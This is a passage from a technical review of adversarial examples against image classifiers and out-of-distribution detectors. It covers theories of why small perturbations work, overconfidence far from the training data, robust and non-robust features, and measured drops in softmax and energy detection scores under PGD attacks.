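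Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and either solid black or solid white on the right. The trained classifier gave the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, a visible change of 0.5 per pixel. Linearity in 10,000 dimensions was not enough to create adversarial examples here, because the classifier used only the pattern that separates the classes.

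Boundary tilting is an alternative explanation. Training images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can put a large weight on a direction with little variation with almost no effect on its accuracy, but this tilts the decision boundary until it passes close to the images.

Tilting could make a score sensitive to changes that barely occur among ordinary images. For example, suppose ordinary images vary by only 0.01 along a pattern of d = 3,072 pixel changes, each 1/√d or −1/√d. If a logit has a weight of 10 on this pattern, the logit varies by 0.1 between ordinary images, which accuracy and ordinary detection tests are unlikely to reveal. But at ε = 8/255, an attacker can move the image by 1.74 along the pattern and the logit by 17.4.

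The two explanations are compatible because, in this example, tilting produces the large weight and the sum over pixels makes the perturbation effective. Tanay and Griffin found that stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the effect in linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples works by removing the tilt.

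Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linearity assumption directly on trained networks. The line between an image and its adversarial version crossed many linear regions, whereas exact linearity would place both in the same region. On ordinarily trained MNIST networks, the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as a random direction. The gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average, so the networks were not even approximately linear over this distance. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

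Their measurements do rule out the idea that a trained network acts as one linear function between an image and its adversarial version. They also suggest that the random-network theorems, which need a nearly constant gradient at least along the path, don't describe these trained networks. The arithmetic of many small changes survives in a weaker form. For any ReLU network,

change in z_k = (average of ∇z_k along the path) · δ

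An attack can therefore succeed even when the gradient varies widely, as long as the average gradient still lines up with δ. PGD also recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can adjust its direction. Bubeck and colleagues point to earlier networks that were trained on single-step attacks and resisted them, but still failed against multi-step attacks.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear regions around images than ordinary networks. The attack-resistant networks were therefore more linear, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks fail because they are too linear. A linear function with small slopes is robust, so the size of the slopes matters more than whether they stay constant.

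### Far from the training data

Near an image, networks with smooth activations fail in much the same way as ReLU networks. Far from all training data, the piecewise linear structure of ReLU networks causes a separate problem, which Hein and colleagues stated as a theorem. For almost any input x, the softmax confidence of a ReLU network on αx approaches 1 as the number α grows. The only condition is that no two classes have identical rows in V in any region.

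The proof follows the ray αx outwards. Linear regions are convex, so a ray that leaves a region can never return to it. As there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on every logit is a straight line in α:

z_k(αx) = α s_k + a_k

The slope s_k is the product of x with row k of V. Because no two rows are identical, one class m has a strictly larger slope than all the others, except for a set of inputs x with zero volume. Its lead over any class j is α(s_m − s_j) + a_m − a_j, which grows without limit, and the softmax gives

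confidence = 1 / (1 + sum over j ≠ m of exp(−lead over j)) → 1

Dividing the logits by a temperature only delays this. Hein and colleagues concluded that no post-processing of the softmax probabilities can solve the problem.

Their theorem does not cover the energy score, but the same straight lines determine it. The following is a derivation from their argument, not one of their results. Taking the largest term out of the sum gives

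energy score = α s_m + a_m + log(1 + sum over j ≠ m of exp(−lead over j))

The last term goes to 0, so the energy score goes to plus infinity if the largest slope s_m is positive and to minus infinity if it is negative. If s_m is 0, the score approaches a_m. For example, with slopes of −1, −2 and −3 and constants of 0, the logits at α = 10 are −10, −20 and −30. Softmax confidence is 99.995%, but the energy score is about −10, low enough for most energy detectors to reject the input. With slopes of 3, 2 and 1, the confidence would be the same, but the energy score would be about 30.

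An energy detector could therefore reject some far-away inputs that a softmax detector accepts, but training may remove much of this advantage. Weight decay pulls the average logit towards a constant. If the average is exactly constant, the logits' slopes along a ray add up to zero, so the largest is positive unless all are zero. The energy score then goes to plus infinity along almost every ray, just as confidence goes to 1.

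Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave differently. Each of their logits is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training images:

z_k(x) = sum over training images x_l of c_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from every training image all the bumps vanish. The logits go to 0, confidence falls to 1/K and the energy score approaches log K. Hein and colleagues proved the result for confidence and calculated how far "far" has to be. The distance r to the nearest training image must satisfy

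r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kτ))

for every class probability to lie within τ of 1/K, where A is the largest total difference between the coefficients of two classes.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen this contrast in experiments. They gave MNIST classifiers 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted any class probability above 50% as an error. A maxout network made an error on 98.35% of the images and an RBF network on none. Near the data, RBF networks still made mistakes, but with low confidence. A shallow one attacked at ε = 0.25 misclassified 55.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% in these mistakes and 60.6% on clean digits. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted attacks had high error even on their training data.

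### Scaled images and optimised noise

Hein and colleagues tested their theorem on networks that are now mainly of historical interest. For each random noise image, they looked for the smallest scaling factor α that produced 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 images, the median α for ordinary classifiers was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on SVHN. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, because their pixel values exceeded 1. But even with the values clipped to between 0 and 1, the CIFAR-10 classifier gave 99.9% of the images a confidence above 95%.

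They also tried two training methods to fix the problem. In confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the network learns to give all classes equal probability on them. Before each training step, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) also alters every noise image with 40 steps of PGD, within ε = 0.3, to make the network as confident as possible. The network then learns to be uncertain about the altered images.

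The final test used new noise images, attacked with 200 steps at the same budget. Even after such large changes, nothing in the images resembled a CIFAR-10 object. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of softmax confidence for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Training | Noise | Optimised noise | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.7 | 3.5 | 85.0 | 85.6 |
| CEDA | 100.0 | 3.2 | 97.8 | 85.0 |
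| ACET | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.1 | 85.2 |

CEDA separated ordinary noise perfectly from CIFAR-10 images, but its AUROC on optimised noise was as low as the ordinary classifier's. Training had lowered its confidence on typical noise images but not on all the images near them. The same happened on SVHN and CIFAR-100, though not on MNIST, where CEDA kept an AUROC of 99.8%. Goodfellow and colleagues reported a similar failure in 2014. They had trained a maxout network to reject Gaussian noise without error, but it was still vulnerable to noise altered by a single gradient step.

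ACET held up, but its test used the same kind of noise and budget as its training. On unaltered CIFAR-100 images, it was no better than ordinary training. It also requires retraining the classifier, so it does not make a score on an existing network more robust. The budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual 8/255, which makes ACET's result more impressive and the failure of the other two less informative about small perturbations.

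### Why distance and small budgets are separate problems

The far-away theorem does not explain adversarial attacks on detectors, because it concerns the limit of large α, and an attacker with a small budget stays close to the starting image. Scaling an image by 8.1 changes a pixel value of 0.5 by 3.55, more than a hundred times a budget of 8/255. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

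The theorem does not imply failure within a small perturbation budget, because it requires only that the slopes in the outermost regions differ, however slightly. If the largest slope exceeds the others by 0.001, its logit still leads by about 10 at α = 10,000. A network could have slopes so small that no permitted perturbation noticeably changes its scores, yet its confidence would still approach 1 as α grows.

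Preventing high confidence far from the data does not protect against small perturbations either. Suppose an engineer adds a first layer that clips every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. ReLU can do this exactly, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) equals x inside the range, 0 below it and 1 above it. Along almost every ray, the clipped input eventually stops changing, and so do the logits and both scores. The rows of V are then all zero, so the theorem's condition no longer holds. But the layer leaves valid images unchanged, so every adversarial perturbation that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 works exactly as before.

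Later remedies for far-away confidence have the same limitation. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the single trained value of each weight with a Gaussian distribution, which represents uncertainty about the weight. Doing this in the last layer alone is enough. For two classes, the logit μ · h(x) becomes approximately

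μ · h(x) / √(1 + (π/8) h(x)ᵀCh(x))

where μ is the mean of the last-layer weights and C is their covariance matrix. Far from the data both the numerator and the denominator grow in proportion to α, so the ratio stays bounded and confidence stays below 1. Engineers can apply one version, the Laplace approximation, to a finished network. Temperature scaling, by contrast, left the network overconfident far away.

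The formula's denominator is always positive, so the method doesn't change the sign of the logit or the decision boundary. Kristiadi and colleagues present this as an advantage because it preserves accuracy, but it also means that every perturbation that changed the label before still does. A score-lowering attack that brings an image to the boundary still reduces its confidence to 50%, the lowest possible value for two classes.

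Bounded confidence can still be high, so a follow-up by the same researchers, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), adds infinitely many ReLU features to the model. The variance of the output then grows with the cube of the distance from the data instead of its square, and the network becomes maximally uncertain far away. Its predictions near the data are unaffected.

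Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, kept ordinary weights and added a class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit is a sum of squared features with positive weights, plus a constant:

z_(K+1) = u_1 h_1(x)² + … + u_n h_n(x)² + b

Along a ray, the squared terms in the new class's logit grow in proportion to α², while the other logits grow at most in proportion to α, so for almost every input the new class eventually has the largest logit. With training or fine-tuning on outlier images, the network also learns to recognise unfamiliar inputs closer to the data. The guarantee again holds only as α goes to infinity. Within a small perturbation budget, the new logit depends on the same features h(x) as the others, and an attacker can include it in the objective.

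Some networks need no such remedy because they use layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input separately. Rashid and colleagues point out that this keeps the logits bounded however far the input lies from the data. Batch normalisation does not bound them, because it uses a scale learned from the training images. However, a bound helps against small perturbations only if it is tight.

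## Which learned features the perturbation exploits

A small perturbation can change a logit greatly if the network is very sensitive to some pattern of pixel changes. Tanay and Griffin thought that such patterns hardly matter for accuracy, and blamed overfitting. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that photographs contain faint patterns that people overlook but that predict the class well, and that a network trained only for accuracy learns to use them. An attacker can then change the prediction by altering these patterns while the visible object stays the same.

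For a detector, this would mean that an attack raises the score by adding real evidence for one of the classes, though humans can't see it. The same perturbation should then also raise the score on other networks trained on similar data.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They consider two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

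average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of every image:

average of (lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all permitted δ) ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above 0 but fails the second even at γ = 0. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

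For a linear feature f(x) = u · x + constant, the largest possible γ is ρ minus the furthest that an attacker can shift the feature within the budget ε:

γ = ρ − ε(|u_1| + … + |u_d|)

At ε = 8/255, an attacker can move an image by 1.74 along a pattern of 3,072 equally large pixel changes. If ordinary images vary along this pattern with standard deviation s, rescaling the feature to variance 1 turns the attacker's shift into 1.74/s. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, the feature is non-robust whenever s is below 1.74, however well it predicts the class. Robustness thus depends on how much images naturally vary along a pattern compared with how far an attacker can move them along it.

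Ordinary training does not take into account whether an attacker can reverse a feature. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of features, and its loss depends only on how well that sum correlates with the label. Adversarial training trains the network on freshly attacked images, which penalises features that an attacker can reverse.

### Filtering the training set

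Nobody can list all the features in a set of photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to filter them. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they picked another training image at random and altered its pixels until its features in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of x. They then gave the altered image the label of x. The random image had no connection with that label, so only features used by the adversarially trained network should predict it. They repeated the procedure with an ordinary network to produce a "non-robust" training set.

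The table shows how classifiers performed on the original test images, in percent. These attacks limit the length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly across the pixels, changes each value by about 2.3/255.

| Training | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
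| Ordinary, robust set | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy against perturbations of length 0.25 from 4.49% to 48.20%, so brittleness depends partly on the data. But the gain does not persist under stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with attacks at ε = 8/255. Ordinary training on the robust set gave 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They concluded that the new network was again using non-robust features, because a training set doesn't determine which features a network extracts from it.

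### Learning from wrong labels

A second experiment tested whether the perturbations themselves contain useful features. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and ran 100 steps of PGD to make an ordinary network predict that class, limiting the perturbation's length to 0.5. They then labelled the altered image with the target class. They chose targets at random in one version of the training set and always used the next class on the list in the other, where they labelled every dog "frog" and every cat "deer". To a person, nearly all the labels in both sets look wrong.

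They trained new classifiers on these images alone and tested them on clean photographs with the correct labels. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and insects.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Next-class targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

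Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the next-class version, a classifier that learned from the visible objects would call a clean dog a frog. A classifier could learn to recognise real frogs only from the perturbations, so these must have contained patterns that real frogs share. This is hard to explain by overfitting alone, because patterns that one network had merely memorised would not help another network classify new photographs.

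When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with next-class targets. The new classifier had mostly learned from the visible objects, since 65.5% of its predictions in the next-class version followed the shifted labels, compared with 16.2% when the perturbations came from an ordinary network.

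Goh (2019) pointed out a weakness in the random version in *Robust Feature Leakage*. A perturbation towards "frog" might also add a faint trace of a robust frog feature. Goh estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. They cannot easily explain the next-class result, because there the robust features of the visible object point to the wrong answer.

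Other researchers have reproduced the main finding, but the size of the effect depends on the attack. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with next-class targets. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) repeated the next-class version at the usual ε = 8/255. The new classifier gave the correct label for 23.7% of clean images and the shifted label for 40.4%, so it learned more from the visible objects than from the perturbations. The perturbations still contained class information, but less than one would infer from the original figures.

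### From features to detection scores

Each logit is also a weighted sum of features, so if a perturbation changes the features h(x) by Δh, then

change in z_k = w_k · Δh

This is exact, however nonlinear the layers below are. If z_k rises by a and the other logits stay the same, then

change in energy score = log(1 + p_k(exp(a) − 1))

where p_k is the class's probability before the attack. The change is positive for every a > 0. Suppose an OOD image has ten equal logits. Raising one of them by 5 increases the energy score by 2.76 and softmax confidence from 10% to 94.3%.

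Softmax confidence can fall at first if the attacker targets a class other than the predicted one. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, raising the second logit from 1 to 4 lowers confidence from 93.6% to 49.5%, although the energy score rises from 4.07 to 4.70. The second logit must reach about 6.7 before confidence returns to 93.6%. Adding features of the class the network already predicts raises both scores from the start.

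The algebra above holds whatever the change in the features consists of. It is a hypothesis that the change consists of class k's non-robust features. The definitions do not imply this for an OOD image, because both of their averages are over the training distribution. For example, a function may track dogs reliably in photographs of animals but respond to house numbers in some unrelated way.

The wrong-label experiment supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the images it perturbed were in-distribution. It showed that a perturbation towards "frog" carried information about frogs even when the image showed a dog. A direct test would be to perturb house numbers from SVHN until a CIFAR-10 classifier gave them high energy scores, label each image with its predicted class, and train a new classifier on them. If the new classifier recognised clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the perturbations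 must have contained features of the classes. Researchers who attack detectors do not seem to have tried this.

### Perturbations that contain no useful features

Nakkiran showed that an attack can succeed without using features that other networks share. The method uses eleven ResNet18 image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. Each step perturbs the image to move the first network towards the target class while keeping the other ten on the correct class. At ε = 8/255, 98.6% of these attacks fooled the first network, but only 0.8% fooled a newly trained one. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

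A new classifier trained on these perturbations learned almost nothing about the real classes. In the next-class experiment, it gave the correct label for 2.5% of clean images and the shifted label for 75.9%. Nakkiran called such perturbations bugs because they exploit quirks of a single network.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no plausible non-robust feature. Every image is almost entirely black or white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand any perturbation up to 0.9. A ResNet18 trained until it had memorised 99.9% of the labels misclassified almost all test images under perturbations of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, which suggests that fitting the wrong labels made the network's function steep.

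Another objection is that the definition does not separate properties of the data from properties of the network. Nakkiran noted that for any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all the data and differs only on other inputs. This matters for detectors because two such features can disagree on OOD images.

In their reply to Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that bugs exist. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features cause part of the problem, so removing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations fail to transfer, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features.

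How common bugs are depends on the perturbation budget. Crawford and colleagues compared the average output of four separately trained networks on each CIFAR-10 image before and after an attack on a fifth network. They divided the difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes involved. In the table, a successful attack counts as a bug if this ratio was below 0.10. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for finding weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

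| Budget | Accuracy under attack (%) | Bugs, ordinary training (%) | Bugs, SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 27.8 |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 39.6 | 16.2 |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 14.5 | 3.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

SAM removed many bugs but left the non-robust features as easy to manipulate as before. The smallest perturbation that changed them averaged 0.013 per pixel value (about 3.3/255) with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 (about 13/255) with adversarial training.

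Crawford and colleagues identify bugs by their failure to affect other networks, so the table is not independent evidence that shared features cause transfer. Their test with random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes is better evidence. After these changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label, while 85.7% of images made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one.

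If score attacks follow the same pattern as label attacks, those at ε = 1/255 should transfer poorly and those at 8/255 much better. But a score-raising attack doesn't have to cross a decision boundary, so the change from exploiting bugs to exploiting features might come at a different budget.

The gradient argument holds whether a perturbation exploits a real feature or a bug, meaning an accident of one network's weights. A perturbation that raises a logit raises that network's softmax and energy scores in the same way in either case.

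### Shortcuts and fragments

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are generally useful. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust sets using supervised learning and three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes noise. They trained a linear classifier on each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with normal images. Across the four methods, the lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

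Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. Consistent with this, attacks transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks with the same architecture.

Softmax confidence and the energy score normally come from supervised classifiers, so a shortcut that all such classifiers learn is enough to give their scores a shared weakness. The prediction that perturbations transfer therefore applies only to networks that learned in the same way. A detector that uses features from a contrastive network might resist perturbations computed on the classifier, though an attacker could still target the detector directly.

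Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that non-robust features are often small parts of visible ones, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained classifiers on mislabelled datasets like those of Ilyas and colleagues, in which only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the classifiers on images in which only robust features should predict the class. If the two types of feature were unrelated, the classifiers should have done no better than chance.

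On one such CIFAR-10 test set, where chance was 10%, the classifier trained with random targets scored 23.4%. The one trained with shifted labels, whose robust features pointed to the wrong class, scored 14.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance was 11.1%, the scores were 28.6% and 24.4%. The margins over chance are small, especially on CIFAR-10, but they suggest some overlap between the two types.

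Springer and colleagues also found that attacks computed on adversarially trained networks transferred better than attacks computed on ordinary ones. If the same holds for detection scores, an attacker without access to the detector could compute the attack on a robust network instead. It would also be hard to remove the features that an attack exploits without losing some that help recognise real objects.

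### Interference between features

Another possible cause, discussed in several papers, is how networks store features. A layer of a few hundred numbers can represent more than a few hundred features by giving each its own direction, as long as few are active at once. This is called superposition. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. An attacker can combine many of these small effects to produce a large change in a feature the classifier relies on.

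*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that adversarial vulnerability in small artificial networks more than tripled as superposition formed, but was cautious about extending the result to real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units, adversarial training reduced superposition. Their evidence for real networks is indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a layer's features, reconstructed the activations of robust ResNet18 networks more accurately than those of less robust ones. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, but they could not vary superposition directly in a real network.

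Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, examined the final layer, where the weight vectors w_k that produce the logits are known. Suppose an attacker moves the features by c times w_k. The logits then change by

change in z_j = c (w_j · w_k)

The target logit rises by c times the squared length of w_k. Every other logit moves too, unless its weight vector is at right angles to w_k.

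If weight decay has shrunk the sum of all the class vectors to zero, the other K − 1 logits together fall by as much as z_k rises. With ten classes, each falls by a ninth as much on average. An attack of this form therefore tends to raise the energy score by raising the leading logit, and softmax confidence by widening the gaps between that logit and the others. When ten vectors of equal length are spread as evenly as possible, each pair has a cosine of −0.11. Stevinson and colleagues measured an average absolute cosine of 0.12 in a CIFAR-10 network whose final layer takes ten inputs. When they reduced the inputs to two, the average rose to 0.61.

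Stevinson and colleagues also tested whether interference predicts the form of an attack. For each label attack on these vision transformers, they compared the actual shift in each uninvolved logit with the shift predicted from the class vectors alone. The average correlation was 0.89 when the layer before the logits had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Interference therefore explained a great deal in heavily compressed networks but little when each class had its own dimension. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

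On this account, attacks should transfer between networks that arrange their features alike. In toy networks, Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement through correlations in the training data. With uncorrelated inputs, independently trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%, and a correlation pattern across all classes raised it to 98%. Transfer requires only that both networks have similar interference, so the perturbation need not contain a pattern that predicts the class in real images.

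### Do attacks on scores transfer?

Most evidence for transfer comes from attacks on predicted labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class set, whose perturbations were computed on a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from this set were also more vulnerable to attacks computed on the ResNet-50, as expected if transfer depends on shared features. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 3,540 ordered pairs drawn from 60 detectors, though these detect fake images rather than unfamiliar inputs. Transfer increased when two detectors shared a backbone network or training data, and which mattered more depended on the attack. Attacks sometimes transferred between less similar detectors too, so keeping a model secret did not make it safe.

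There is little direct evidence for out-of-distribution scores. Chen and colleagues assumed access to the weights of the network under attack, so their results show that a score is brittle but not whether other networks share the weakness. A simple experiment would be to train two ordinary classifiers independently on CIFAR-10, perturb SVHN images to raise the scores of the first, and measure the AUROC of softmax confidence and energy on the second, with random noise of the same size as a control. Published results for this exact comparison are hard to find.

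Lyons Keenan and colleagues used perturbations designed to make the softmax probabilities more or less even, and tested them on the relative Mahalanobis distance. That score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes and does not use the softmax, yet its AUROC fell significantly. An attack can therefore carry over between different scores on one network. This fits the idea that the damage occurs in the shared features, but it provides little evidence about transfer to another network.

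*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) found that averaging the scores of several detectors made attacks harder. If every perturbation transferred perfectly between detectors, an attacker could fool the average as easily as a single detector. The improvement therefore suggests that the detectors' weaknesses overlap only partly, although averaging could also help by smoothing the combined score.

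If score attacks failed to transfer between two ordinary classifiers at a perturbation size of 8/255, that would be evidence against the idea that detectors are brittle because classifiers share non-robust features. Either detector would still be vulnerable to an attacker with access to its weights, because the attack needs only the gradient of that network's logits.

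## How far detection falls when the score itself is attacked

In 2026, Stoica and colleagues ran PGD directly on the softmax and energy scores of ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers, to compare them with their own smoothing defence. Each attack took 40 steps along the gradient of the score under test and altered only the ID images or only the OOD images. They averaged the results over three training runs and six OOD datasets, including SVHN, Textures and MNIST. The classifiers came from the OpenOOD benchmark, so Zhang and colleagues' published results for the same networks can serve as a baseline without an attack. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

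| ID data and attack | Score | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, score-raising | Softmax | 89.8 | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, score-raising | Energy | 90.0 | 55.2 | 22.9 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, score-lowering | Softmax | 89.8 | 68.4 | 48.7 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-10, score-lowering | Energy | 90.0 | 72.3 | 51.2 | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-100, score-raising | Softmax | 78.6 | 43.1 | 21.8 | 5.7 |
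| CIFAR-100, score-raising | Energy | 80.2 | 47.4 | 22.7 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-100, score-lowering | Softmax | 78.6 | 49.7 | 32.4 | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-100, score-lowering | Energy | 80.2 | 48.8 | 20.5 | 2.1 |

Changing each pixel value by two brightness steps (2/255) reduced detection performance by 17 to 36 points for both scores. On CIFAR-100, this pushed every result below 50%. At 4/255, half the usual budget, only the energy score on CIFAR-10 stayed above 50%, and only against score-lowering attacks.

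### What an AUROC of 3% means

At an AUROC of 3.8%, a random CIFAR-10 image scores higher than a random attacked OOD image less than 4% of the time. The detector does worse than guessing because it still responds strongly to its input, but the attack has reversed the ranking.

The attacker doesn't need to go this far. Lyons Keenan and colleagues define both attacks by the detector's threshold. With a score S for which higher means more in-distribution, and a threshold t, the definitions become:

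- Score-lowering attack: for an ID image x, find δ within the budget such that S(x + δ) < t.
- Score-raising attack: for an OOD image x, find δ within the budget such that S(x + δ) ≥ t.

An attack succeeds once the score crosses t, but PGD continues until it runs out of steps, so the attacked OOD images end up scoring higher than nearly all the ID images. An AUROC near zero therefore shows that the attack can push scores well past t. A detector reversed to reject high scores would accept ordinary OOD images, whose scores are low, even though its AUROC on these attacked images would be about 96%. An attacker who knew about the reversal could also stop at a score typical of ID images.

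FPR95 measures the harm from a score-raising attack more directly than AUROC. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it was 99.99% for both scores, so the detectors rejected about one attacked image in ten thousand. A detector that accepted 95% of images at random would have rejected one in twenty. At 2/255, both AUROCs were still above 50%, but FPR95 was already 92.6% for softmax confidence and 93.8% for energy. A detector with a fixed threshold can therefore lose nearly all its value before its AUROC falls to chance.

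FPR95 is harder to interpret for score-lowering attacks. These attacks leave the OOD images unchanged, so FPR95 can rise only if the threshold is recomputed on the attacked ID images and falls. In practice, an engineer would have set the threshold on clean images. The attack would then make the system wrongly reject some ID images, and neither FPR95 nor AUROC measures the fraction rejected.

### Energy's advantage does not survive

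Without an attack, the energy score has only a small advantage over softmax confidence on these networks. Its AUROC is 0.2 points higher on CIFAR-10, which is less than the variation between training runs, and about 1.5 points higher on CIFAR-100. Under attack, its AUROC is lower in eight of the twelve comparisons, including all four at 8/255. The differences range from 4.3 points in favour of energy to 16.4 points against it.

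Energy did not have a lower FPR95 than softmax confidence in any of the twelve comparisons, although Liu and colleagues had measured energy's largest gains on that metric. Those gains came from a different network, a WideResNet, so energy may never have had them on ResNet-18, even without the attacks.

Energy did keep a small lead on a network trained to resist attacks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on attacked ID and outlier images and compared several scores on it at 8/255. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the same six OOD datasets.

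| Score | No attack | ID images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 89.87 | 76.80 | 78.52 | 61.82 |
| Energy | 91.12 | 78.17 | 79.96 | 62.66 |

The lead of about one point hardly changed under attack. But the attack targeted the entropy of the softmax output, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the classes, rather than each score separately. A direct attack on energy might have lowered its figures further. The choice between the two scores mattered far less than the network's training.

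### The large gap on CIFAR-100

The scores differ most clearly under the score-lowering attack on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, which left softmax confidence at 18.5% and energy at 2.1%. Softmax confidence's higher result could reflect real robustness or a weak attack. Rounding is an obvious possible cause of a weak attack, because it can erase the gradient of softmax confidence on ID images.

Stoica and colleagues also attacked GEN, a generalised entropy score computed from the softmax probabilities of all the classes. Its AUROC fell to 3.7%, close to that of energy. Perturbations within the budget can therefore flatten this network's softmax output, but an attack on the largest probability alone apparently failed to find many of them.

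Rounding explains the CIFAR-10 results less well. It should be a bigger problem there, because the classifier is right 95% of the time, compared with 77% on CIFAR-100, and is probably close to certain more often. Yet the three scores ended up much closer together, at 27.9% for softmax confidence, 26.0% for GEN and 20.8% for energy.

Another weakness of the attack may fit the pattern better. Suppose the attack has brought an image to the boundary between two classes, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The gradient of log confidence then puts weights of 0.51, −0.49 and −0.02 on the three logit gradients. A step against this gradient lowers the logit of one leading class and raises the other's, so the two classes swap places and confidence stays near a half. Confidence can fall much lower only if the third class gains probability, but that class's weight is almost zero.

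On CIFAR-100, the probability is spread over a hundred classes, so many unattacked OOD images probably have a confidence below a half. An ID image stuck at a half would still outscore them. With ten classes, fewer OOD images score that low, so getting stuck would weaken the attack less. This would explain the large gap on CIFAR-100 and the small one on CIFAR-10, but it is a conjecture from the formula, not a measured result.

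Either problem can be avoided with a different objective. To lower softmax confidence, both Chen and colleagues and Lyons Keenan and colleagues push the probabilities towards equality by minimising

−(log p_1 + … + log p_K) / K = energy score − average logit

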